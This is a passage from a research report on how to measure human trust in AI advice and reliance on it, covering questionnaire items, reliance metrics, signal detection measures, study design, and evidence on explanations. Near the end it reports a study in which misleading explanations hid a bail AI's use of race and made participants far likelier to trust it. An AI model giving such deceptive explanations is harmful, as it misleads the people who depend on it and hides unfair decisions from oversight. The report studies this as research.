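- "The company that runs this search engine is honest."

The wording should match the decision researchers want to explain. If they are studying whether people accept individual answers, they need the first statement, or at least the second. A general question can miss what people have learned from particular cases, as it largely did in the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues.

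Broad statements may also be hard to answer. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people who know nothing about how a health-advice AI works can say whether it behaves "in an underhanded manner", as a Jian item requires. A statement about the company helps explain who signs up for a service but has little to do with whether a particular answer is right.

### Separating belief from intention

In the medical experiment with hedged answers, the measured drop in trust depended heavily on the choice of scale. First-person hedges lowered the intention score by 0.34 points but the belief score by only 0.04. Kim and colleagues took the separate belief and intention questions from scales that McKnight and colleagues developed in 2002 for online shopping.

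If Kim and colleagues had measured only intentions, they would have found that trust fell while decisions improved. If they had measured only beliefs, they would have found the same improvement but no change in trust. Averaging the two scores would have given a drop of 0.19 points, about half the drop in intentions and harder to detect.

Researchers can use either the belief questions or the intention questions to measure trust, but they have to say which they used. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to the intention questions, while Lee and See define it as an attitude about whether the system will help, which is closer to the belief questions. Beliefs and intentions usually rise and fall together, but Radensky and colleagues found in 2023 that a system's stated confidence could affect them differently, which is partly why Kim and colleagues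 measured both.

Intention items shouldn't be used to measure belief, since annoyance alone can make people want to use a system less. They aren't a substitute for measuring behaviour either. In the first two studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, trust scores and a few background variables accounted for more than 70% of the variation in agreement with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the student support task, where people made real choices, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement with the AI. The tasks differed, but part of the gap surely arises because people rated their trust and stated their intentions one after the other, answering similar questions about an imaginary system.

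### Asking for a percentage

A trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be checked against the AI's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a user trusts the system too much. Users' answers can be checked if the questionnaire asks, "Out of 100 questions like these, how many would the AI answer correctly?" If the AI gets 70 right, a fall in the average estimate from 85 to 72 brings users' trust closer to the truth, while a fall from 72 to 59 takes it further away. The two changes might look identical on a seven-point scale.

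Researchers should calculate the size of each person's error before averaging. If the correct answer is 70 and two users answer 50 and 90, their average is correct even though each is off by 20.

Questionnaire designers also need to decide which accuracy figure to compare ratings with. Ventura and colleagues told participants how accurate their skin-lesion AI was overall, but each participant saw only 15 cases, on which the AI did better or worse than that. The researchers compared participants' ratings with both figures. If an AI is right 85% of the time in general but got 9 of a participant's 15 cases right, an answer of 60% is correct for those cases and 25 points too low for the system overall. The question should specify either "the questions you have just seen" or "questions like these in general".

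Percentages work for single answers too. A person can state the probability *r* that an answer is right, and researchers can give her a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if it is right and *r*² if it is wrong. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which is lowest when *r* = 0.7. Subtracting the penalty from a bonus therefore rewards her for stating what she believes. Ventura and colleagues also paid a bonus for accurate estimates of the AI's quality, which encouraged participants to think carefully without giving them a reason to exaggerate their trust.

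Accuracy is only part of what people mean by trust. A user may think an AI is right 95% of the time and still refuse to rely on it because its rare mistakes are dangerous. This is a reason to keep some ordinary trust items alongside the percentage.

### When to ask, and how often

Most researchers hand out the questionnaire once, at the end. In an experiment described in Scharowski's dissertation on trust in AI, 380 people set prices for apartments, saw an AI's suggestions and could revise their figures. They followed suggestions to lower the price more than suggestions to raise it. The researchers could see this pattern because they recorded a decision for each apartment, but they could not check whether trust followed it too because they had asked about trust only once.

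Asking about trust before the task as well as after it gives researchers a baseline. Asking during the task shows which events change trust, but a 12-item checklist after every answer would tire people, so short scales and single items are useful there. People should give their final ratings before they learn how well they or the AI did, unless the researchers want to measure the effect of learning this.

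Several items are better than one because the quirks of each partly cancel out. If items correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of a scale with *k* of them (the share of variation in the score that isn't noise) is

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When items correlate at *r* = .5, one item has a reliability of .5, three items reach .75 and six reach .86. Measuring trust with only one such item would shrink a true correlation of .35 with behaviour to about .25. Adding items helps less when they are near-duplicates. The five TAIGHA trust items correlate at .75 on average, so the formula gives about .86 for two of them and .94 for all five. The three-item short form of the Jian checklist has an alpha of .97, which implies an average correlation above .9, so researchers who use it are in effect asking one question three times. The short form is fine for tracking a general opinion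 from moment to moment, but researchers can learn little from it about what that opinion consists of.

### Checking that ratings mean the same thing

To compare trust between two versions of a system, researchers have to assume that people in both groups use the items in the same way. This property is called measurement invariance. A simple model of one item is

rating = baseline + weight × trust + noise

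An item's weight is how strongly it reflects trust, and its baseline is the rating people give at some fixed level of trust. If the weight is the same in two groups, the difference between their average ratings is the weight times the difference in trust, plus any difference in baselines. A design that changes the baseline can therefore shift the average rating just as a change in trust would.

The Hoffman scale includes the statement that the tool "works very quickly". Suppose researchers add a 30-second delay that leaves everyone's opinion of the answers unchanged but lowers the rating of this statement by two points. The average of the eight items falls by 0.25, so the delay seems to have reduced trust.

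The standard test fits the factor model to both groups together, first letting weights and baselines differ, then forcing the weights to be equal, and then the baselines too. If the fit gets clearly worse (by a common rule, if the comparative fit index drops by more than .01), at least one item works differently in the two groups. Researchers can then find that item and compare the groups on the others. The test requires a few hundred people per group. In a smaller experiment, researchers can at least report the change in each item, since a lower trust score that comes entirely from the item about speed probably doesn't reflect a fall in trust.

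Few validation studies show whether people in the groups compared here read the items the same way. Scharowski and colleagues fitted their models separately to each kind of video, and the Hoffman scale performed well in nearly all of them, but a model can fit two groups separately even if their baselines differ. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* reports acceptable invariance between men and women. This supports comparing men with women, but it doesn't show that people who see hedged answers read the items the same way as people who see plain ones.

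A related problem can arise when the same person rates a system twice. Before using a medical search engine, someone may rate its reliability by the standards of ordinary web search. After asking a few questions about drug doses, she may compare it with a doctor instead. If her rating falls from 6 to 4 but she thinks throughout that it is right 80% of the time, her standard has changed rather than her opinion of its accuracy. Quality-of-life researchers call this response shift.

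Researchers can check whether people have become stricter in their ratings by asking them, at both times, to rate an imaginary search engine that gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Nothing about this engine changes, so if its average rating also falls from 6 to 4, people have become stricter. Subtracting the change for the imaginary engine from the change for the real one gives a rough correction. Researchers can also ask people afterwards how they would now rate the trust they had at the start, but this depends on their memory.

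### A short questionnaire

An experiment on a medical search engine could use these eleven items. Agreement runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Item | Answer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of 100 medical questions like these, how many would you get right without this search engine? | 0–100 | Before and after |
| 2 | Out of 100 medical questions like these, how many would this search engine get right? | 0–100 | Before and after |
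| 3 | Imagine a search engine that gets 80 out of 100 of these questions right. It is reliable. | Agreement | Before and after |
| 4 | This search engine gives reliable answers to medical questions. | Agreement | Before and after |
| 5 | How likely is it that this answer is correct? | 0–100% | After some of the answers |
| 6 | I am confident in this search engine's answers to medical questions. | Agreement | After |
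| 7 | This search engine often gets medical questions wrong. | Agreement, reversed | After |
| 8 | I would choose this search engine for my next medical question. | Agreement | After |
| 9 | I would follow its answer if I had no way to check it. | Agreement | After |
| 10 | I would feel uneasy acting on its answers. | Agreement | After |
| 11 | I trust the company that runs this search engine to treat its users fairly. | Agreement | After |

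Items 1 and 2 show whether a user thinks the engine knows more than she does, which affects whether she should follow it. If the questions come in types that users can recognise, researchers should ask item 2 about each type. The average of items 4, 6 and 7 measures belief in competence, and the average of items 8 and 9 measures intention. Researchers can also use item 7 to identify people who agree with everything, and item 3 to check for response shift in item 4. Items 10 and 11 measure unease and trust in the company, so they belong in neither average.

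Nobody has validated this set as a whole, and researchers would need a few hundred people to test whether items 4, 6 and 7 belong together. The set has only one item on unease and two on intention, which is few for measuring either. People tend to choose round numbers when giving estimates out of 100, and some find such estimates difficult. Item 5 is the most likely to change what it measures, because people who have to judge whether an answer is correct may check it more carefully than they otherwise would. Researchers who use it should leave it out for a randomly chosen group and compare that group's decisions with everyone else's.

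## How should reliance and performance be measured alongside trust?

To show a dissociation, researchers need to measure changes in what people do or how often they are right, as well as changes in trust reported on a questionnaire. They measure reliance and accuracy in several ways, and the same answers can look like severe over-reliance by one measure and moderate over-reliance by another.

### Counting the same answers in different ways

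In the earlier example, a user answered 100 two-choice questions with help from an AI that was right on 70, both before and after a change to its design. Suppose she had also answered each question herself before seeing the AI's answer, and never changed an answer the AI agreed with.

| First answers | Questions | Switched to the AI's answer, before the change | Switched, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
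| User and AI both right | 52 | – | – |
| User and AI both wrong | 8 | – | – |
| User wrong, AI right | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| User right, AI wrong | 22 | 16 | 4 |

Her first answers were right on 74 questions (52 plus 22), so she was slightly more accurate than the AI. The usual measures have the following values.

| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all questions | 90/100 = 90% | 78/100 = 78% |
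| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ first disagreements | 30/40 = 75% | 18/40 = 45% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers | 24/30 = 80% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right AI answers rejected ÷ right AI answers | 4/70 = 6% | 4/70 = 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | Own errors corrected ÷ own errors that met right advice | 14/18 = 78% | 14/18 = 78% |
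| Relative self-reliance | Own right answers kept ÷ own right answers that met wrong advice | 6/22 = 27% | 18/22 = 82% |
| Team accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all questions | 72/100 = 72% | 84/100 = 84% |

The switch rate excludes the 60 questions on which she and the AI agreed from the start, but it doesn't account for whether the AI was right. It therefore fell even though her decisions improved.

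A subtler problem with the over-reliance rate is that it includes the eight questions that she and the AI both got wrong, where the AI did not mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues argue that there is a big ethical difference between AI advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that merely matches her own wrong one. Their two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, therefore use only the questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the example, this discards 60% of the data.

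Researchers also use different denominators to calculate over-reliance. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI. By that definition, the user's over-reliance before the change was 16/40, or 40%. It was 80% by the definition in the table, and 73% if we divide the right answers she gave up by those she could have kept. Readers can convert one figure into another only if the researchers publish the counts.

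Studies have to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, because a user who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Measuring only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look like a clear success.

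The ratios also don't show whether the AI helped, since that depends on how many questions fall into each group. Two subtractions do:

gain over the AI alone = own right answers kept − right advice rejected = 6 − 4 = 2

gain over working alone = own errors corrected − own right answers given up = 14 − 16 = −2

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone, but their formula for checking this compares the team only with the person. Before the change, the user working with the AI got two more questions right than the AI alone, but would have done better without it. After the change, the user got 14 more right than the AI alone and 10 more than they would have without it.

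Some of this is recoverable from studies that never asked for a first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that when questions have two options, the agreement rate, the team's accuracy and the AI's accuracy together determine how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Solving their equations gives

right AI answers accepted = (agreement + team accuracy + AI accuracy − 100) ÷ 2

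in percentages of all questions. For the user before the change, this is (90 + 72 + 70 − 100) ÷ 2, or 66, as it should be. Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. One lowers agreement from 50% to 30% and the other raises it to 90%. Anyone who published only the accuracy would report the two as equally good, although the first group now rejects most of the AI's right answers and the second accepts all of its wrong ones.

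### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, such as a price, people can move part of the way towards the AI. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down. Someone who guesses 10, sees the AI's 14 and settles on 13 has a weight of 3/4. The weight doesn't show whether the move was wise. If the truth is 12, moving halfway to the AI's answer removes the error, but moving all the way leaves one as large as the original. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the AI's answer, and erratic when the two are close. For example, a person who guesses 13.5, sees 14 and ends on 15 has a weight of 3.

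Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, measure trust as the difference between a person's first and final answers, though in this report's terms it measures reliance. They don't divide this difference by the initial gap between the person's answer and the AI's, so the result depends on the size of that gap. Fully accepting an answer one point away counts for less than moving halfway to an answer four points away. In their experiment, 167 people predicted students' grades with help from a better or a worse AI. The people with the better AI significantly reduced their error after seeing its predictions, and the people with the worse one did not. Finding this required measuring error, because a three-point shift can move an answer toward the truth or away from it.

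### Telling right advice from wrong

A person who starts accepting more right advice may have learned to recognise it, or she may have become readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of right advice a person accepts when she first disagreed with it, and *F* the share of wrong advice she accepts when she first disagreed. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

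*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The first number, *d*′, measures how well she tells right advice from wrong. The second, *c*, is her threshold for accepting advice, and it is negative if she leans towards accepting. With few questions, *H* or *F* is often 0% or 100%, which makes *z* infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, gives a simple remedy, which is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

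With that correction, the user in the example had a *d*′ of 0.14 before the change, barely better than chance, and 1.57 after it. Her threshold rose from −0.65 to 0.07. She became much better at judging the AI's advice and less inclined to accept it. If we had included the questions on which she and the AI agreed from the start, her *d*′ before the change would have been 0.72, because her own knowledge would have counted as skill at judging advice.

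Stated trust seems to be related more to users' threshold for accepting AI advice than to their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own errors but also abandoned more of their own correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason found a similar pattern at the level of individual decisions. If this holds generally, a design can improve users' ability to discriminate, measured by *d*′, while trust rises, falls or stays the same.

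In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, which covered tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When correct advice contradicted people's first answers, they adopted it 34% of the time. When their first answers were correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answers 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a high threshold for accepting advice (0.63), so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and rejected most of both.

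Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the AI and a person answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a *d*′ of 0.48, which is barely better than that of the people who received advice. Most of the advantage seems to have come from a lower threshold for siding with the AI, which improved accuracy because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

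*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in a user's threshold for accepting the AI's advice. For instance, a user who corrects five more of her own errors but gives up five more of her own right answers has the same accuracy as before. *d*′ and *c* are also incomplete, because neither accounts for how often the AI is right, and a low threshold that is sensible with an excellent AI is harmful with a bad one.

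### Comparing people with an ideal user

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask how much a person loses by relying on an AI badly. They imagine an ideal user who sees the same first answers and advice as the real person, knows how likely each is to be right, and always picks the likelier one.

Suppose the 40 disagreements in the example come in two types that the user could recognise, with 20 of each. The AI is right on 16 of the first type and 2 of the second. An ideal user would follow the AI on the first type and keep her own answer on the second, getting 16 + 18 = 34 of the disagreements right. With the 52 questions that she and the AI both got right, her score would be 86. Guo and colleagues also calculate the best score for someone who switches as often as the real user does but chooses the best questions to switch on. With 30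 switches, that person would follow the AI on all of the first type and ten of the second, and score 78.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 86 | 86 |
| Ideal choices with the real user's number of switches | 78 | 84.8 |
| Real user | 72 | 84 |
| Lost by switching too often or too rarely | 8 | 1.2 |
| Lost by switching on the wrong questions | 6 | 0.8 |

They then divide both losses by the maximum possible gain from combining the person and the AI. Here that gain is 12 questions, the difference between 86 and the 74 that the user gets right alone.

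Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with law school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI. Making people warier of the AI in general would therefore have improved their performance very little, however much it lowered their trust.

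In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by consulting her own judgement. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding a design that makes the human-AI team much better than the AI alone.

The benchmark is easy to set too high. If every question is unique, researchers can't tell from the data alone which errors were predictable. Treating all 40 disagreements as predictable would raise the ideal score in the example from 86 to 92 and make the user's shortfall look six questions larger. Guo and colleagues recommend also calculating a cautious version, which groups similar cases and checks the result on held-out data. The ideal user also has to know the payoffs, and outside the laboratory people may disagree about how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

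### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025. They found three competing views of what it is, which can give the same behaviour quite different labels. Ten experiments took the traditional view and measured only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view and used the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took the dominance view and measured whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

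| First answer, AI's answer, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

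"Beneficial over-reliance" is a poor name for correcting a mistake by following good advice, because readers who skim abstracts could easily take it for a problem.

Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in which the designs or conditions tested improved appropriate reliance, five in which they made it worse and six with no clear effect. Designs that made people think harder or offered a second opinion tended to help, while several kinds of explanation made no difference. A tally like this is hard to interpret because a design that makes people accept more AI advice, whether right or wrong, would score well on relative AI reliance but badly on over-reliance.

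Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. A novice who can't judge the subject has little basis for judging advice about it, so these experiments may understate how well professionals would do. Raees and Papangelis list only nine that measured trust with a questionnaire, though they omit Schemmer and colleagues, who also used one. Experiments without a trust questionnaire could not have detected a dissociation between trust and behaviour.

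### Asking for an answer first

The switch rate, weight of advice and the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues all require each person to answer before seeing the AI's answer. People do this in a two-step workflow, whereas in a one-step workflow they see the AI's answer straight away. Having people commit to an answer first gives researchers more to measure but also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that people anchor on their first answers, and that this partly explains why their participants accepted so little correct advice.

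The evidence conflicts on the direction of the change. Spillner and colleagues found that the two-step workflow made people accept more wrong advice, but they also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to answer first.

The workflow can affect whether a design appears to raise or lower trust. In the student support task, explanations went with slightly higher trust in the two-step workflow, where people answered first (3.34 with explanations, 3.20 without), and slightly lower trust in the one-step workflow, where they did not (3.09 and 3.25). The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. Researchers who used only one workflow might have reported that explanations raise trust or that they reduce it, depending on which workflow they chose. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a design in the workflow its users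 will have.

If a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's, researchers can use the accuracy of a separate group that works without the AI. Suppose people without the AI get 74.3% of questions right where the AI is right, and people with it get 94.3%. If nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with, the AI's users have corrected (94.3 − 74.3) ÷ (100 − 74.3), or 78%, of the errors they would have made. This is the same relative AI reliance as in the table of measures. On questions where the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the accuracy of people with the AI divided by the accuracy of people without it. This method measures only whole groups, so it can't show which individuals relied on the AI well. It also assumes that people who see the AI's answer first would otherwise have worked through the question as carefully as people with no AI.

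### What noise does to a correlation

Noise is part of the reason why stated trust and reliance correlate so weakly. The standard formula for its effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, researchers will on average observe 0.6 × √0.45, or 0.40.

Questionnaires often reach a reliability of 0.9, but measures of behaviour seldom do, because each person makes so few relevant decisions. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged 16 reviews, and the AI was right on eight. Participants' first answers were right a little over half the time, so each person's relative AI reliance depends on about four reviews. Suppose people's true switch rates average 35%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A switch rate measured from 5 disagreements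 would then have a reliability of about 0.35, rising to 0.69 with 20 disagreements and 0.85 with 50.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives an estimate of the correlation without measurement error. If the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation of .25 that Spillner and colleagues found between trust and switching would become about .37, which is still not strong. The correction is only as good as the reliabilities used in it, and it magnifies chance errors along with the correlation.

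Noise can weaken the correlation between trust and behaviour, so a weak correlation is not evidence of a dissociation. Noise also makes a difference between two group averages harder to detect, but it doesn't shrink the difference in points or reverse its direction. To show a dissociation, researchers need to change something and see the averages for trust and behaviour move in opposite directions.

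### A study that could establish a dissociation

To test whether warnings about an AI's weak spots lower trust while improving decisions, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI with warnings, the same AI without warnings, or no AI. Including a group without an AI would show whether either version improves decisions compared with working alone. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedging improved accuracy, but people with no AI still scored slightly higher. A random half of each AI group would answer before seeing the AI's response, so that researchers could measure switching and check whether asking for a first answer changed the results.

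The AI has to make enough mistakes to measure, at a known rate. Drawing each person's questions at random from a large pool keeps the result from depending on a few odd cases, as it may have in the student support task. If the real AI is right 90% of the time, researchers may want to include extra errors and then reweight the results. With such an AI, the user in the example would be accurate about 87% of the time if she accepted 94% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If she accepted only 40% of wrong answers, her accuracy would rise to 91%, a gain of 4 points instead of the 12 in the original example. But people who see many mistakes may become warier than real users would, and reweighting can't correct for that.

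Participants should also have a reason to care whether their answers are right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of decision-making with AI that used crowd workers. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 41 mentioned only a flat payment. Participants on a flat payment earn the same whether or not they check the AI's answer, so they may accept more wrong advice than people with something at stake. A bonus for each right answer is a cheap way to give them that stake.

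Before collecting data, researchers should register a prediction for each outcome, such as that ratings of the AI's competence will fall and team accuracy will rise. They should name the trust scale, because a design can lower one trust score and leave another almost unchanged, as hedged medical answers did. If they predict that reliance will improve, they should say whether they mean that people will use the AI more or that they will choose better when to use it.

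The analysis should keep all participants, including those who quit, in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. Researchers can collect a trust rating early and test how much missing final ratings could change the result. If 190 of 200 people finish with an average trust of 3.0 out of 5, the average for all 200 would be 2.9 if the other ten gave the lowest possible rating and 3.1 if they gave the highest. With that much dropout in both groups, a fall of 0.34 points, the larger of the two drops in the medical experiment, would remain even if the missing ratings reduced it as much as possible. If a quarter of the participants quit, missing ratings that extreme would erase the fall.

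To claim that trust fell and accuracy rose, researchers need both differences to be statistically significant in the predicted directions. They don't have to tighten the usual 5% threshold for running two tests. If either change is not real, its test has at most a 5% chance of being significant by chance, so the chance that both tests are significant is no higher than 5%. Requiring both results does call for a larger sample. A study needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If the two tests are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With about 235 people per group, each test has a 90% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 81%.

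If one result is significant and another is not, that doesn't show that the two differ, though people often conclude that it does. Schemmer and colleagues reasoned this way about a version of their AI that highlighted important words in hotel reviews. Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was barely significant, and relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. Trust hardly changed (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale). They concluded that people had not simply become more willing to accept advice. But acceptance rose by 9.3 points for right advice and 2.4 points for wrong advice, a difference of 6.9 points. Judging from their test statistics, the standard error of that difference is roughly 6 points if the two changes are independent, so chance could easily have produced it.

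*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another, but made no significant difference to how often people overrode wrong advice. When tested directly, the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .387). The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

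If accuracy rises significantly and measured trust falls by an amount that isn't statistically significant, actual trust may have fallen, stayed the same or risen a little. To claim that it stayed the same, researchers should decide in advance the largest change they would consider negligible, say 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

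## Do explanations build trust, and do they improve decisions?

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued that people will not use an AI model they do not trust, and that explanations can help them decide whether to trust it. They introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of a complex model by fitting a simpler model to similar cases and showing which features, such as words or parts of an image, mattered most. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues quote a stronger version of the argument, that explainability is "a suitable means for facilitating trust".

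The best-known test of LIME supports the original argument better than it supports the short version. People judged an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that significantly fewer of them trusted this bad model after they saw an explanation that exposed the problem.

"Explanations build trust" can mean any of four things:

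- people say they trust an AI more when it explains its answers;
- people use its advice more;
- people get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones;
- people's final decisions become more accurate.

Evidence that explanations have one of these effects is often weak evidence that they have another. Suppose explanations make people accept an AI's answers to two-choice questions 10 percentage points more often, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 4 points, although they have become no better at judging the advice. If it is right 40% of the time, their accuracy falls by 2 points.

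### Stated trust

The evidence that transparency increases stated trust is stronger in surveys than in experiments. For *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. The effect of transparency on trust was the most common cause-and-effect relationship among them. Of the 103 findings on this effect from observational studies without controls, 94 (91%) reported that transparency increased trust. Of the 14 from controlled experiments, eight (57%) reported an increase and six reported no effect.

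One likely reason for the gap is that survey respondents often rate both how transparent a system seems and how much they trust it. Anyone who likes the system may rate it highly on both, which would produce a correlation even if transparency had no effect. But with only 14 experimental findings, the true share of increases could be anywhere from about 33% to 79% by the usual calculation. Transparency also covers more than explanations, and a count of findings doesn't show how large the effects were.

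Most medical imaging studies that measured trust also reported that explanations increased it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. However, the reviewers rated about 60% of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, largely because so few clinicians took part (the median was ten). Twenty of the studies had no formal comparison condition. The largest, with 118 participants, compared three kinds of explanation only with each other, so it could not show whether people trusted the AI more with an explanation than without one.

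A better-designed study found that explanations raised trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose photographs of skin lesions, first alone, then with an AI's diagnoses, and then with both diagnoses and explanations. The explanations named the features of melanoma that the AI had detected and marked where they were. Trust was 17.5% higher with explanations than with diagnoses alone, though this headline figure makes the increase sound larger than it was.

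The average ratings that Chanda and colleagues report, apparently out of 10, rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95, or about 3.5%. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which gives rises more weight than falls. If one rating goes from 4 to 8 and another from 8 to 4, the average rating stays at 6, but the average percentage change is (100 − 50) ÷ 2, or +25%. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so growing familiarity with the AI could account for some of the increase.

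In other experiments, explanations lowered stated trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw highlighting on four words in each tweet that had driven the classifier's decision, some saw it on four random words, and others saw no highlighting. The 286 people with valid answers filled in Körber's trust questionnaire afterward.

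| Classifier's accuracy | Trust (1–5), words that mattered | Trust, random words | Trust, no highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Highlighting never raised trust, and both kinds lowered it with the best classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected humanlike reasons. The words that actually influenced the classifier were statistical clues, which may have looked odd to people who already knew why a tweet was offensive.

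Sadeghi and colleagues found the opposite with much worse explanations. Their 162 participants predicted whether someone was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. They received advice from a supposedly smart system that guessed at random. Half the participants also saw a plausible justification for each guess, drawn from real data, such as that 86% of people with similar characteristics were at low risk. The data were accurate but had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. People who saw these justifications still reported significantly more trust.

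To explain such conflicts, Sadeghi and colleagues propose that the effect of explanations depends on how easily people can judge the answer themselves. Anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive, so a strange explanation counts against the classifier. Most people can't judge a stroke prediction, so they rely on whether the explanation sounds reasonable. This seems right to me, but their experiment could not test it because it used only hard tasks.

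Misleading explanations can also hide a fault that truthful ones would reveal. Lakkaraju and Bastani built an AI that made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race. Their 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the AI when a misleading explanation hid its use of those features. Later papers disagree about what the misleading explanation was compared with. It was no explanation according to *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, but a truthful explanation according to Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. The second comparison would produce a larger difference, because a truthful explanation would have lowered trust.

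### Use

Many papers that report an effect on "trust" actually measured how much people used the AI. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with a total of 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimates and revised their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision what the couple had decided.

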